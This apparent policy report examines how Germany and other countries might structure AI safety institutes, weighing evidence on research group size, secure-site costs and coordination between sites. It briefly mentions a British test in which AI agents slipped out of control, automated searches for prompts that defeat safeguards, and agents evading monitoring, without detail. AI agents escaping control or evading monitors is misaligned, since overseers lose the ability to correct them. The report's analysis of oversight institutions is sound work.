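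The division of labour is also awkward. The British institute's July incident was both a cyberattack, which is the BSI's subject, and a loss of control over AI agents, which is a safety matter. If something similar happened in a German test, two agencies under two ministries would need to agree on what had happened before anyone could advise the chancellor. They may manage this well, but nobody has said publicly who decides if they disagree.

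The government calls this a first phase. In the second, it plans to enlarge the institute and have it study the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. It also wants the institute to pass security findings to companies and civil society. Pralle and colleagues want the institute to look beyond general-purpose models too, for instance at models trained on genomes that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Neither the BSI nor BNetzA specialises in pathogens, so Germany would have to hire biologists or add a node that does, such as the Robert Koch Institute, its public health agency.

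### A company or a roof

Two groups had already told the government what to build. Bitkom wants a single institute in the form of a GmbH, a limited liability company, which the federal government would own outright. It should work like a high-performance technology start-up inside government. Bitkom's plan runs roughly as follows:

1. The cabinet decides to found the company, which it can do quickly.
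2. The government recruits a technical director with an international reputation, who then picks the founding team.
3. Parliament passes a law that lets the company pay above federal rates and, in time, see classified material.
4. The company gets at least €100 million for its first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. The government releases the money in stages, as top staff arrive.

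The company would test frontier models, research safeguards and write regular situation reports for ministries. It would deal only with threats to national security and sovereignty, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom would not have it work on regulation, employment law, data protection, AI ethics or promoting German competitiveness. Bitkom wants one ministry clearly in charge, to save time on coordination.

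The staged payments protect taxpayers from funding an institute that can't attract good people, but they also make recruitment harder. Strong candidates will want guaranteed money for a team and computers, and under this plan much of that money arrives only after strong candidates have signed. Bitkom's long-term funding guarantee would help, but only if its conditions are light.

The other plan came from seven researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the CISPA centre for information security, Oxford and Freiburg. One of them, Kevin Baum, wants "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, frontier developers, German industry, science, politics and authorities such as the BSI and BNetzA. He told CERTAIN that Germany should not "simply build another centre and contribute to fragmentation". In this design, the institute's value lies in connecting people who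 already work elsewhere.

According to Wählisch, researchers from DFKI also want the remit to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and policing. An umbrella structure suits a remit this wide, because no single team could cover it. It suits frontier testing less well, because someone within the structure has to hold the unreleased model, own the secure computers and respond when a test goes wrong, and a list of interfaces doesn't settle who that is.

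Each plan fits the interests of the people behind it. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including, by its own account, nearly all the global players, and many of them would prefer an institute that can't regulate. DFKI and CISPA would be obvious centres to include under an umbrella organisation. That doesn't make either plan wrong, and the two are easier to combine than they look. A federal company could employ thirty or fifty testers and pay DFKI and CISPA for research. The main decision for Germany is how many people the centre should employ itself. Funding was less disputed, since most German proposals asked for between €60 million and €75 million a year or more.

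### What a company would change

Pralle and colleagues also favour a GmbH, mostly for practical reasons. They point to SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which is a GmbH wholly owned by the government. Its own statute, in place since 2023, lets it set its own pay where it has compelling reasons. The agency can also carry 30 per cent of its annual federal money into later years and move that share between approved purposes. Ordinary federal budgets run year by year, but priorities in AI testing can change within months.

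The company form alone provides few of these freedoms. SPRIND has them because parliament wrote them into law, and a GmbH without such a law would still face many of the same restrictions. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get similar freedoms. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal form.

A company would not be politically independent either. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions and request any information. That would keep the institute accountable to elected ministers, but a hostile government could redirect it about as easily as the White House redirected the American institute. An enabling law that fixed the company's task and its right to publish could make that harder. Wählisch similarly asks for stable funding and the freedom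 to publish inconvenient findings.

The two agencies have enforcement powers, which may make developers reluctant to show them confidential models. Neither plan would share this disadvantage of the current arrangement. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the future institute share only general findings with the agencies. If the government follows this advice, the agencies that started the institute will end up outside it, and the second phase will be closer to founding a new institute than to extending the existing one.

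### The contest between cities

At least six cities came up as possible homes for the institute. Saarbrücken, the capital of the small state of Saarland on the French border, made the most determined bid. The city has DFKI, CISPA, a university, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of both the BSI and BNetzA. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly including the institute's rent for a time. Several local research institutions signed a letter of support.

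Bavaria campaigned for Munich, which has technology companies and researchers. Individual members of the federal parliament supported Darmstadt, which is strong in engineering and cybersecurity, and Dresden. Bonn's advantage was a possible site beside the BSI's headquarters, and Berlin's was the presence of the ministries.

The German government chose Berlin, reportedly to have the institute close at hand. Pralle and colleagues think this was right, because much of the work will be urgent advice and conversations about classified material, which are easier in the same city. They compare it with the foreign intelligence service, which moved its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. They also expect recruiting to be easier in Berlin.

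The government settled only the first phase, though, and it could reasonably leave the rest open. A virtual institute needs meeting rooms more than laboratories, so choosing a temporary site has few drawbacks. It makes sense to choose a permanent site only after knowing how many staff the institute will have and whether it will do its own research.

Politics probably mattered too. Germany has long spread its federal institutions across the country, and Saarland presents its bid as part of its shift from old industry to technology. Rehlinger is a Social Democrat, but the Christian Democrats in her state parliament, who usually oppose her, also called for Saarbrücken. The two parties govern together federally. The interior minister, who shares responsibility for the institute, comes from the party that leads Bavaria's government. Any final choice of site would have disappointed somebody the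 coalition needs, and starting in Berlin let the coalition postpone that choice.

Saarland's economy minister complained that he would have preferred a single decision about the whole institute on its merits, and said the state would try again in the second phase. The delay also means that, until then, researchers deciding whether to join don't know which city they would work in. An obvious compromise is to put an advisory office in Berlin and a laboratory in Saarbrücken or Munich. That would please more people, but it would split the institute between two cities for reasons that have little to do with testing AI.

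### Existing expertise or a cheap start

Governments choose a network because the experts already work elsewhere and would be hard to move, or because a network lets a government announce an institute without paying for one. Ministers will normally give the first reason in public, so their actions are a better guide to their motives.

Funding is the most useful sign of whether a government wants the expertise in its network. A BSI analyst who spends a month testing a model has a month less for other work, so a government that wants the expertise will pay the nodes for extra posts, or at least say which of their old duties they may drop. If the same staff get a new title but no new money, the government has mostly saved itself the cost of an institute. Canada does well by this measure because it pays researchers to do new work at their universities. India also pays, but too little for the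 spokes to do the main job.

If the purpose of a network is to use expertise, it should include the places where the experts are. France's network clearly does. Germany's first phase seems odder, because the nucleus includes a network regulator but not DFKI and CISPA, which have many of the country's specialists in machine learning and its security. This choice has reasonable explanations, since ministries can instruct their own agencies immediately and the BSI is used to handling classified material. But these are reasons of speed and control, and they suggest that the government picked the nucleus because it was available.

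A quick start can still be worth having. In the summer of 2026 Germany depended heavily on what partners abroad chose to tell it about new models, so two agencies working in August were more useful than a perfect company in 2028. The risk is that the stopgap becomes permanent, because once an institute has a name and a seat in international meetings, a finance minister can reasonably ask why it needs €75 million a year.

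How a government would spend extra money also indicates whether it prefers a network. A government committed to the network would fund the existing nodes, while one that saw it as a first step would hire its own staff under one roof. Wildberger's promise of an institute on the British model suggests that Germany would hire its own staff. Appointing a technical director, budgeting for new posts and passing an enabling law would be good evidence that he meant it, and Germany could do all three before choosing a city for the institute.

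## Critical mass: how large a research group has to be

People who argue for a single institute often say that a research group needs critical mass, a term from nuclear physics, but they use it for different things:

- a quality threshold, or the size below which a group's research is markedly worse;
- a fixed cost, or what a government must spend on a facility before anyone can work in it;
- a range of specialists, or the different kinds of expert that one task needs.

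The advice depends on why a group needs to be large. A government with enough staff can reach a quality threshold at several sites, but it pays a fixed cost again at each one. If a site lacks a specialist, the government may be able to borrow one without hiring anybody.

### How quality rises with size

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure the quality threshold with a model inspired by statistical physics. In a group of N researchers, each person contributes an average amount p through their own work, and each pair who exchange ideas adds a further amount q. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the group's total output is

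pN + qN(N − 1)/2.

Dividing by N gives output per head, which Kenna and Berche call quality. It is linear in N, equal to a + bN, where a = p − q/2 and b = q/2. Newcomers add their own work and slightly improve their colleagues' work.

Quality can't keep rising at the same rate as a group grows, because nobody can exchange ideas with 200 people. At some size, called the breakpoint, the group splits into subgroups. Beyond that size, quality rises more slowly or stays flat.

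Kenna and Berche fitted this model to results from Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded university research in 67 subjects. They turned the grades into a score out of 100. A "group" here means everyone a university entered in one subject, so it is closer to a department than to one professor's laboratory.

The breakpoint is about 25 people in physics, which is mostly experimental, and four or fewer in pure mathematics, since mathematicians often work alone or in pairs. Computer science, the nearest subject to AI evaluation, has three candidates that fit the data about equally well: 11, 33 and 49. Kenna and Berche think this is because the subject combines several kinds of work, from formal theory to experiments. They left out engineering because they found no clear pattern there. Unfortunately, building and running evaluations is partly engineering.

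They use the term "critical mass" only for half the breakpoint. A new researcher joining a group below that size would add more to the field by joining a large group instead, but quality does not jump suddenly at that size. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015) rejects the idea that good research is impossible below some minimum size.

### Splitting 200 researchers

Total output is the number of researchers times their quality. Suppose a government divides T researchers into k equal groups. If the groups are all below the breakpoint, their combined output is

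aT + bT²/k.

The second part shrinks as k grows, because splitting a group removes pairs of colleagues. If every group is above the breakpoint and quality is flat there, the total is T times that quality, however many groups there are. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *The extensive nature of group quality*, likewise find that, apart from small corrections, any division of staff between two groups is equally good if both stay above the breakpoint.

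*Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) reports that in statistics and operational research, the quality of a group of N people is about 15 + 1.9N up to a breakpoint of 18 people, and about 51 beyond it.

| Arrangement | Quality score | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 200 | 51 | 10,200 |
| Four groups of 50 | 51 | 10,200 |
| Twenty groups of 10 | 34 | 6,800 |

Splitting the researchers into four groups doesn't reduce their output, while splitting them into twenty reduces it by a third. The figure for a group of 200 is a guess, though, because the largest group in the statistics data had 30 people. Such a guess can be badly wrong. For example, the formula for applied mathematics gives a group of 200 an impossible score of 112 out of 100.

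Kenna and Berche (2010) report in *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* that computer science groups larger than 49, the highest candidate breakpoint, scored 57.5 on average. At that average, one group of 200 and four groups of 50 would have the same total score, about 11,500. Splitting the 200 people into groups of ten would lower the total a lot if the true breakpoint is 49. If it is 11, the total would fall less, but it would still fall because quality keeps rising with group size after the breakpoint in that version of the fit.

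So if the model is right, a country with 200 researchers would lose little by dividing them among a few large centres. Dividing 30 researchers would matter more, since under the statistics formula one group of 30 would score 51 and three groups of ten would score 34.

A joint entry from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities bears on whether a virtual institute counts as one large group. It included 30 statisticians, more than any other entry, and scored 31, while the formula predicts 51. Kenna and Berche excluded it from their fit, arguing that it was not a single cohesive group. The two universities also made a joint entry in applied mathematics, but including or excluding that one made no appreciable difference to the fit. This is too little evidence to say that joint groups do badly, but a government shouldn't assume that staff spread across several sites amount to one large group.

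### Do large groups get better, or do good groups get larger?

Good departments win more money and attract more applicants, so they grow. This would produce a link between size and quality even if colleagues did not help each other. Kenna and Berche accept that success causes growth but think this is the lesser effect. They argue that if success were the main cause of growth, size and quality would keep rising together, with no breakpoint.

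That argument is not very strong, because the curve could flatten for other reasons. A department may stop growing because it has enough staff to teach its students, however good its research is. It may also be well known enough to attract the best applicants already, so that further growth doesn't affect whom it can hire.

The breakpoints are also less certain than single numbers make them seem. For statistics, a smooth curve fits the data almost exactly as well as two straight lines. In computer science, size accounts for less than half of the variation in scores, and many small groups scored higher than larger ones.

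The scoring may have favoured size too. For computer science, 70 per cent of the grade came from the research itself, 20 per cent from the research environment, including income, studentships and seminars, and 10 per cent from signs of esteem such as prizes. A large department can more easily show a busy seminar programme, whether or not its papers are better.

The slope therefore probably overstates what a government would gain by merging groups, because putting five weak groups of ten under one director will not by itself turn them into a strong group of fifty.

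### Evidence for smaller groups

In *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker seem to contradict Kenna and Berche. They emailed 2,849 leaders of British biology groups and used the answers of 398 who had stayed at one institution for five years. The average group had 7.3 people, including the leader. Over five years, a group published about 10.1 papers plus 1.9 for each member besides the leader.

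By that formula, one group of 20 people publishes about 46 papers, while four groups of five together publish about 71. But the four groups have four leaders. Cook and colleagues found no sign that large groups became less efficient, and the tenth member added as many papers as the second. They think output per head falls because a leader contributes more than anyone else, and a bigger group has more people per leader. They recommend funding more leaders, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as a leader, but concede that hiring more leaders would probably lower their average quality.

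If anything, selection strengthens their case. Better leaders tend to win more grants and hire more people, so some of the papers from large groups would have appeared even if the groups had been smaller. Their case is weaker in that the leaders reported their own group sizes, and those with small or unproductive groups may not have replied.

Cook and colleagues counted the people working for one leader, while Kenna and Berche counted a whole department, which explains most of the apparent contradiction between their findings. A department of 50 made up of seven small groups fits both findings, and so does a national institute with many small teams.

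*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether to give large grants to a few researchers or smaller ones to many. Nineteen of the studies compared grant size with results such as papers and citations. In 17, larger grants brought no benefit, worse results, or gains that shrank or stopped above some level. That level varied widely, from about $750,000 for laboratories in one American programme to about $4.5 million for basic research grants in another. The other two studies found that more money helped, but neither tested whether the gains shrank above some level.

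Large grants mostly don't look good in the review, even though they should have an advantage because funders usually try to give them to the best researchers. One South African study in the review dealt with this selection more directly by matching holders of well-funded research chairs with similar researchers who had none. Each additional publication cost 22 times as much from the chair holders.

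Aagaard and colleagues deliberately left out studies of departments, institutions and countries, so their review doesn't show whether a government should build one institute or five. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews studies of both teams and institutions. Of 12 papers about research teams, three found that larger teams were more productive for their size and three found the opposite. Of 13 papers about universities and research institutes, nine found that larger ones were more productive for their size and three found the opposite. This count ignores the quality of the papers, which surely varies, but it supports small teams inside a large institution.

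### Small teams and new ideas

Another argument for small teams is that they have more original ideas. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They count a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if later papers usually cite both. Disruption fell steadily as team size increased.

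An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. To check whether this was because original people prefer small teams, Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes, controlling for subject. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained, so that preference doesn't explain most of it.

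The disruption score is a weak measure for comparing teams of different sizes because it depends on how many references a paper lists. The more a paper cites, the more likely it is that a later paper will cite one of the same sources, which lowers the first paper's score whatever its content. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, studied 47 million papers and found that larger teams list more references. When they randomly deleted references until papers by teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive instead of less.

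They then built a new measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time. By this measure, average disruption rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure ranked prize-winning and other recognised breakthroughs far above ordinary papers, while the old one ranked two of the six sets of breakthroughs below ordinary papers.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, answered earlier critics by showing that work from small teams takes longer to gain attention. With only five years of citations, large teams looked more disruptive, but with ten or more, small teams did. The delay doesn't explain Huang and Xie's reversal, which held with up to 30 years of citations. But Lin and colleagues had also adjusted for the number of references, so the two sides still disagree about how to do that properly.

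The new measure may partly reflect popularity, because a paper scores well if it attracts many more citations than the sources it drew on, and large teams attract more citations in general. Huang and Xie also don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive. The safest conclusion is that this evidence doesn't justify choosing small centres for the sake of originality. In any case, a "team" in all these studies is the list of authors on one paper, and three people at a large institute can write a paper together as easily as three at a small one.

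### Why papers are a poor guide to testing

An evaluator has to give a correct answer while it is still useful, often before a release date. Paper counts don't measure this. They also leave out findings that go only to a developer or a minister, and the work of carefully running a familiar test on a new model, which is a large part of the job.

The British panels came closer to judging quality, because experts assessed the work instead of counting it. But they graded up to four pieces of work per researcher, produced over more than six years, so a department could score very well and still be unable to test a new model within two weeks.

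Research on how to make AI systems safe resembles the work in these studies more than testing does, because researchers choose their own problems, publish most of what they find and can wait for a good idea. For such research, the evidence favours small teams with plenty of colleagues nearby, which several centres of about 50 people could provide just as well as one centre of 200. Fixed costs and the range of specialists probably matter more for testing.

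### What each secure site costs

A centre that holds unreleased models needs isolated computers, controlled rooms, security staff and people who can monitor tests as they run. It needs most of this whether it employs ten testers or a hundred.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each secure site costs £4 million a year before any testing starts, and each tester costs £250,000 a year, including computing power. A government with k sites and an annual budget of £B million can afford (B − 4k)/0.25 testers.

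| Annual budget (illustrative) | One site | Two sites | Four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 24 testers | 8 testers | Not affordable |
| £30 million | 104 testers | 88 testers | 56 testers |
| £66 million | 248 testers | 232 testers | 200 testers |

Each extra site reduces the number of testers by 16, whatever the budget. A second site would cut the number of testers by about 6 per cent at the British institute's budget of £66 million, and by two thirds at £10 million.

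The losses from fixed costs also add to those from small groups. Four sites sharing £66 million would have 50 testers each, just above the highest breakpoint for computer science. Sharing £30 million, they would have 14 each, which is below the breakpoint in most of the subjects Kenna and Berche studied.

The real figures could be quite different. Even a modest budget could cover two secure sites at £1 million each, but at £15 million each Britain would have to consider carefully whether to build a second. A government considering a network should therefore estimate this cost before it chooses the number of centres.

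Making only some centres secure can also reduce costs. Testers can study open-weight models on ordinary computers, and a partner centre can design a test and send it to the secure site to run. Evaluation software also has a fixed cost, but a second centre can copy software such as Britain's Inspect for almost nothing, so this cost is no reason to have only one centre.

### Specialists, and how to divide them

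The range of specialists is closer to a true threshold than anything in the university data. A team without a biologist can ask a model how to make a pathogen but can't tell whether the answers are right, so it can't run even a weaker test of whether the model would help someone make one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full set of tests needs eight kinds of specialist, with two of each so that work continues when someone is ill or leaves. One centre then needs at least 16 people. Three centres that each run the full set need at least 48, including six in the scarcest specialism, and a small country may not have six who are good enough. Each extra centre that runs the full set has to hire the rarest experts again.

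Not everyone in the group has to be an employee. The American institute borrowed people with security clearances from other agencies through its TRAINS taskforce. Borrowing works well for a biologist needed for a few weeks at a time, but less well for the engineers who run every test. The institute also still needs someone on staff who knows enough biology to ask for the right help.

How a government divides its staff may therefore matter more than how many centres it has. If each centre had its own subject, with cyber testers in one city and biologists in another, each group of specialists would stay whole and the quality threshold would be little obstacle. The drawback is that people at several centres would have to work together on any test that crosses subjects. Having every centre cover every subject would let the centres check each other, but it would split each specialism into smaller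 groups and require many more people.

The same reasoning applies inside a single institute, which can be large and still have a chemistry team that is too small. A hundred technical staff spread over five subjects are five groups of 20, unless people in different subjects improve each other's work. Cyber testers and safeguards specialists probably do, since both try to get a model to misbehave, but cyber testers and biologists may help each other less.

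### If AI agents do more of the testing

AI agents could reduce the number of staff an evaluation needs, but it is unclear by how much. The British institute has automated its search for prompts that defeat safeguards, which a machine can repeat far more often than a person can. Someone still has to decide what to test, check that a task is solvable and judge surprising results. Mistakes in task instructions contributed to the institute's July incident, and such mistakes become more expensive when an agent runs a faulty test a thousand times.

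If testing needed fewer people, small centres could more easily have enough staff, but secure sites would cost as much as before. In the £30 million example, one site takes 13 per cent of the budget. If agents let half as many people do the same testing, the total cost falls to £17 million and the site's share rises to 24 per cent. Some of the saving would probably go on computing power for longer test runs.

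## Coordination costs: what working across sites takes away

Even if every centre in a network has enough staff and a secure site, the network may produce less than the same people would in one building. Some of the money goes to travel, legal agreements and the salaries of people who arrange meetings. Other losses are harder to see because they don't appear in the accounts. For example, a tester waits two days for an answer, two centres build the same tool, or nobody suggests a joint test because it would be too much trouble to arrange.

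### How the number of links grows

If n centres all deal with each other directly, they have n(n − 1)/2 links. If one is a hub and the others deal only with it, they have n − 1. Going from eight centres to 16 therefore raises the number of links from 28 to 120 without a hub, and from seven to 15 with one.

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), so there are 45 possible pairs of members. Members that want more than the network offers make separate arrangements. In May and June 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany.

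A hub reduces the number of links between centres but not the number of questions they need to settle. Suppose each pair among eight centres has one question a week. If the centres work directly with each other, each handles seven questions. If one of them acts as a hub, all 28 go through it, four times as many as any centre handled before. If the hub has too few staff, every other centre waits for it. A hub saves work mainly when it can answer many questions at once, such as by setting one format for reporting results.

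Counting links also overstates the problem when centres have little to discuss. Two centres that study unrelated subjects may need to talk only twice a year.

### How tasks depend on each other

In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson described three ways in which tasks can depend on each other:

- pooled dependence, where people work separately and someone adds up the results;
- sequential dependence, where one person's output is the next person's input;
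- reciprocal dependence, where people keep adjusting their work to what the others have just done.

Common rules are usually enough to coordinate pooled work. Sequential work also needs a schedule, and reciprocal work needs frequent contact, which takes the most effort to maintain between sites.

As an invented example, suppose testers have an unreleased model for ten working days, and settling a question takes an hour inside one building but a day between two agencies. If the agencies test different subjects and combine their results at the end, they lose about a day. If one agency writes the tasks and the other runs them, they may lose two or three. If they have to change the tasks eight times because of how the model behaves, they lose eight of the ten days, while testers in one building would lose eight hours, or about one day.

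| Work of an AI safety institute | Main kind of dependence | What passes between people |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for safety research | Pooled | Proposals and finished papers |
| Standard tests of open-weight models | Pooled | Scores and test settings |
| Tests that one centre writes and another runs | Sequential | Tasks, then results |
| Standards and methods | Sequential, with some reciprocal drafting | Drafts and comments |
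| Situation reports for ministers | Pooled, then reciprocal | Findings, then arguments about what they mean |
| New tests of an unreleased model | Reciprocal | Surprising results and changes to the test |
| Advice in an emergency | Reciprocal | Whatever people have just learned |

Work that sites can divide may turn into work that needs quick back-and-forth between the people doing it. Several sites could have split the 122 runs in Britain's July cyber exercise, but the response to the alert was reciprocal work that couldn't wait.

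### Research projects at several universities

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students, and their members did less to coordinate their work. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were the coordination activities that best predicted good results.

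Cummings and Kiesler then used a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. They found that insufficient coordination explained the link between having more universities and having fewer results. Coordination is easier to change than geography, but researchers on these projects probably coordinated less because it was harder, and doing more of it would have taken time from their research. Poor results may also have reduced coordination, since people stop holding meetings about a project that is going badly.

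NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a collection of abstracts from an American research centre, summarises a 2005 study of 62 projects from a programme that ran in 1998 and 1999. Projects that combined more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects with more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing researchers together in person slightly reduced these problems.

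In a 2008 study of 3,911 pairs of collaborators, pairs who had already done a project together had stronger working ties, and distance and differences in discipline weakened those ties less. University researchers mostly choose their partners, but a government that links centres by decree may put together people who have never met. Canada had an advantage because CIFAR already knew most of the researchers it might fund.

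These projects are an imperfect guide to AI testing. They weren't randomly assigned to one university or several, and harder problems may need more universities. In the 2005 study, the researchers reported their own outcomes and worked before video calls and shared documents were common. Training students also counts as a success for a university project, while an AI safety institute needs a correct result before a deadline. The finding that an extra university caused more trouble than an extra discipline is still useful, because nearly every AI safety institute has to mix disciplines.

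### Remote teams and new ideas

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. Their main measure was the disruption score, as in the research on small and large teams. They also used statements in 89,575 papers about what each author did.

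| Measure | Same city | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a positive disruption score | 28% | 22% |
| The same, after controls | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents with a positive disruption score | 67% | 55% |
| The same, after controls | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| Chance that a scientist helped conceive the research | 63% | 51% |
| Chance that a scientist helped perform the experiments | 42% | 43% |

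The disruption figures for different cities are for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. The last two rows cover 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team.

Only about 15 per cent of the difference in disruption remains after Lin, Frey and Wu control for factors such as team size, field, period and the individual author. A gap of 0.9 percentage points in papers is small, and researchers dispute the disruption score. Lin, Frey and Wu found a similar result in a comparison that used neither citations nor controls. Teams in one city introduced a new scientific concept in 0.40 per cent of their papers, compared with 0.32 per cent for other teams.

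The evidence about roles is more useful for designing an institute. Scientists working with people in other cities were much less likely to help decide what to study, but about as likely to perform experiments. The same pair of scientists was also less likely to conceive a project together when apart, though the difference was only about two percentage points after controls.

Distance affected junior researchers most. In teams from one city, the gap between two authors' citation counts made little difference to how likely they were to conceive the research together. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33 per cent for authors with equal citation counts to 23 per cent for those with the largest gap. If a safety research network works the same way, a junior researcher at an outlying centre will tend to carry out other people's ideas. Distance should hinder running an existing test less than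 choosing what to test.

### Whether the penalty is shrinking

In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) studied existing teams whose members moved to different institutions. They counted work as disruptive if its disruption score was in the top 10 per cent. After the members separated, a team was 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, compared with an average of about 10 per cent.

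That average covers years in which the effect changed a lot. It was negative until 2010, too small to distinguish from zero between then and 2015, and positive afterward. Chen and colleagues credit better technology, such as video calls, shared documents and cloud storage. Teams in countries with more broadband connections also suffered less from working across sites. They estimate that the penalty almost disappears at the highest broadband level in the data, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

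The reversal is also uncertain. Papers from after 2015 had at most about five years to collect citations, and disruption scores can change as more citations come in. Lin, Frey and Wu used the same database, and Frey worked on both studies, but they found a smaller change. The penalty for papers fell from about 1.3 percentage points before 2000 to 0.8 after, while the penalty for patents did not shrink. However, they treated everything after 2000 as one period, so their average could hide a late reversal.

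Studies of scientific collaboration differ on how the effect of distance has changed. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.6 million preprints (papers posted online before journal publication). They found that the effect of distance on collaboration rose sharply from about 2018 to 2021, then declined until the end of 2023, when their data stop. But *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that distance has generally become a greater obstacle to international collaboration over time, especially in the physical sciences.

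Neither result measures how well distant partners work together once they have started. A government that funds a network has already chosen the partners, so it matters less whether they would have found each other.

Venturini and colleagues also found that new preprints received fewer citations after 2020, even when they excluded work on COVID-19. They suggest that the loss of face-to-face meetings harmed quality. The decline is a trend across all preprints, so it could have many other causes. In Lin, Frey and Wu's data, papers by more distant teams received more citations within five years.

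The penalty for today's teams is therefore probably smaller than the one Cummings and Kiesler reported in 2005 and 2007, at least when people mostly exchange files and hold planned meetings. There is less reason to think that technology has replaced unplanned conversations.

### Distance, separate employers or mixed disciplines

A team spread over three universities usually has three locations and three employers, and often several disciplines. If distance makes coordination difficult, a government can pay for travel or move people. If having separate employers makes it difficult, the government needs to change contracts and rules, and moving everyone to the same city won't help much. If people from different disciplines misunderstand each other, they need training or a colleague who knows both subjects.

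Mixing disciplines seems to be the smallest problem. It can weaken the ties between two people, according to the 2008 study of pairs, but it did not reduce a project's outcomes in the 2005 study.

The effects of distance and of having several employers are harder to separate. Lin, Frey and Wu counted two universities in Pittsburgh as one place, so their study is mainly about distance, but most of their remote teams probably had several employers. Chen and colleagues counted any two institutions as separate, even in the same city. A better study would compare four groups: one employer in one city, one employer in two cities, two employers in one city, and two employers in two cities.

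Some evidence suggests that having separate employers makes coordination harder, regardless of the distance between sites. Cummings and Kiesler (2011), in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*, describe a project that could not move equipment from one of its universities to another because of accounting rules and legal barriers. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) adds that universities differ in their calendars, their technology and their rules on human subjects and intellectual property.

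National borders seem to add to the effect of distance. *How international research teams respond to disruption in their mobility patterns* (2023) cites a finding that collaboration falls off exponentially with distance in Europe but as a power law in the United States. Exponential decline is much steeper over long distances. Europe's many languages may explain part of the difference, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of different institutions.

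Even a single employer can have trouble using people at several sites. *Expertise and Collaboration in the Geographically Dispersed Organization* (Boh, Ren and colleagues, 2007) studied 493 projects in one professional services organisation with many offices. It argues that managers avoid staffing a project across sites unless a distant expert helps meet the customer's needs, and that dispersed projects earn more when their members' expertise fits the job well. An AI safety institute could sensibly follow the same rule and involve a second site when it has a specialist the first one lacks. Adding sites just to give each a share of the work is usually wasteful.

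The British institute's San Francisco office has to coordinate across a long distance and, for most of the year, an eight-hour time difference, but everyone works for the same employer. The two agencies in Germany's first phase are both based in Bonn but answer to different ministries. Weekly visits would therefore do little for Germany, which mainly needs a rule about who decides.

### Remedies

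Dividing responsibility clearly is the easiest remedy, and Cummings and Kiesler's 2007 study suggests it is one of the most useful. Before a joint test starts, the centres can spend an afternoon writing down who chooses the tasks, who may stop a run and who tells the minister. This can't cover every surprise, but it saves people from working out who is in charge when one happens.

Some direct evidence supports regular visits, although the 2005 study found only a slight benefit. Visits might help more if centres scheduled them while people are still choosing what to study, since research on remote teams suggests meeting at that stage and working apart once there is a plan. Visits also give people experience of working together, which may make later projects easier.

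A person with a joint appointment works for two centres, and can carry knowledge between them and use both sets of computers without a new agreement each time. The evidence for these benefits is indirect, and the two managers may both want the person's time in the same week. University staff may also gain little from helping another centre if their promotion depends on publications. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) recommends changing promotion rules to recognise contributions to teams.

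A single budget holder would address problems like the equipment that couldn't be moved. A single funder is not enough, since the universities in Cummings and Kiesler's studies shared a funder and still had the problems of separate institutions. Someone has to be able to move money, staff time and machines between centres during a project. In a hub-and-spoke network this would normally be the hub, which would then have more decisions to make. Central control of budgets would also make the other centres less independent, so a government that wants the centres to check each other may prefer to keep their budgets separate.

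A government can also divide the work so that little has to pass between sites. Giving each centre its own subject keeps specialists together. If the centres also report results in a common format, reciprocal work between them becomes pooled work, and the constant adjustment happens inside each centre. But this requires subjects that can be studied separately. If one centre designs cyberattacks and another studies how agents evade monitoring, the two will need to talk constantly about an agent that does both.

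### Common software: Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

Common software makes it easier to divide work in this way. AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in May 2024. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, an Inspect evaluation has three parts: a dataset of test questions and target answers, a solver that runs the model on the questions, and a scorer that marks the results. One centre can write these parts and send them to another, which can run the test without first asking how it works.

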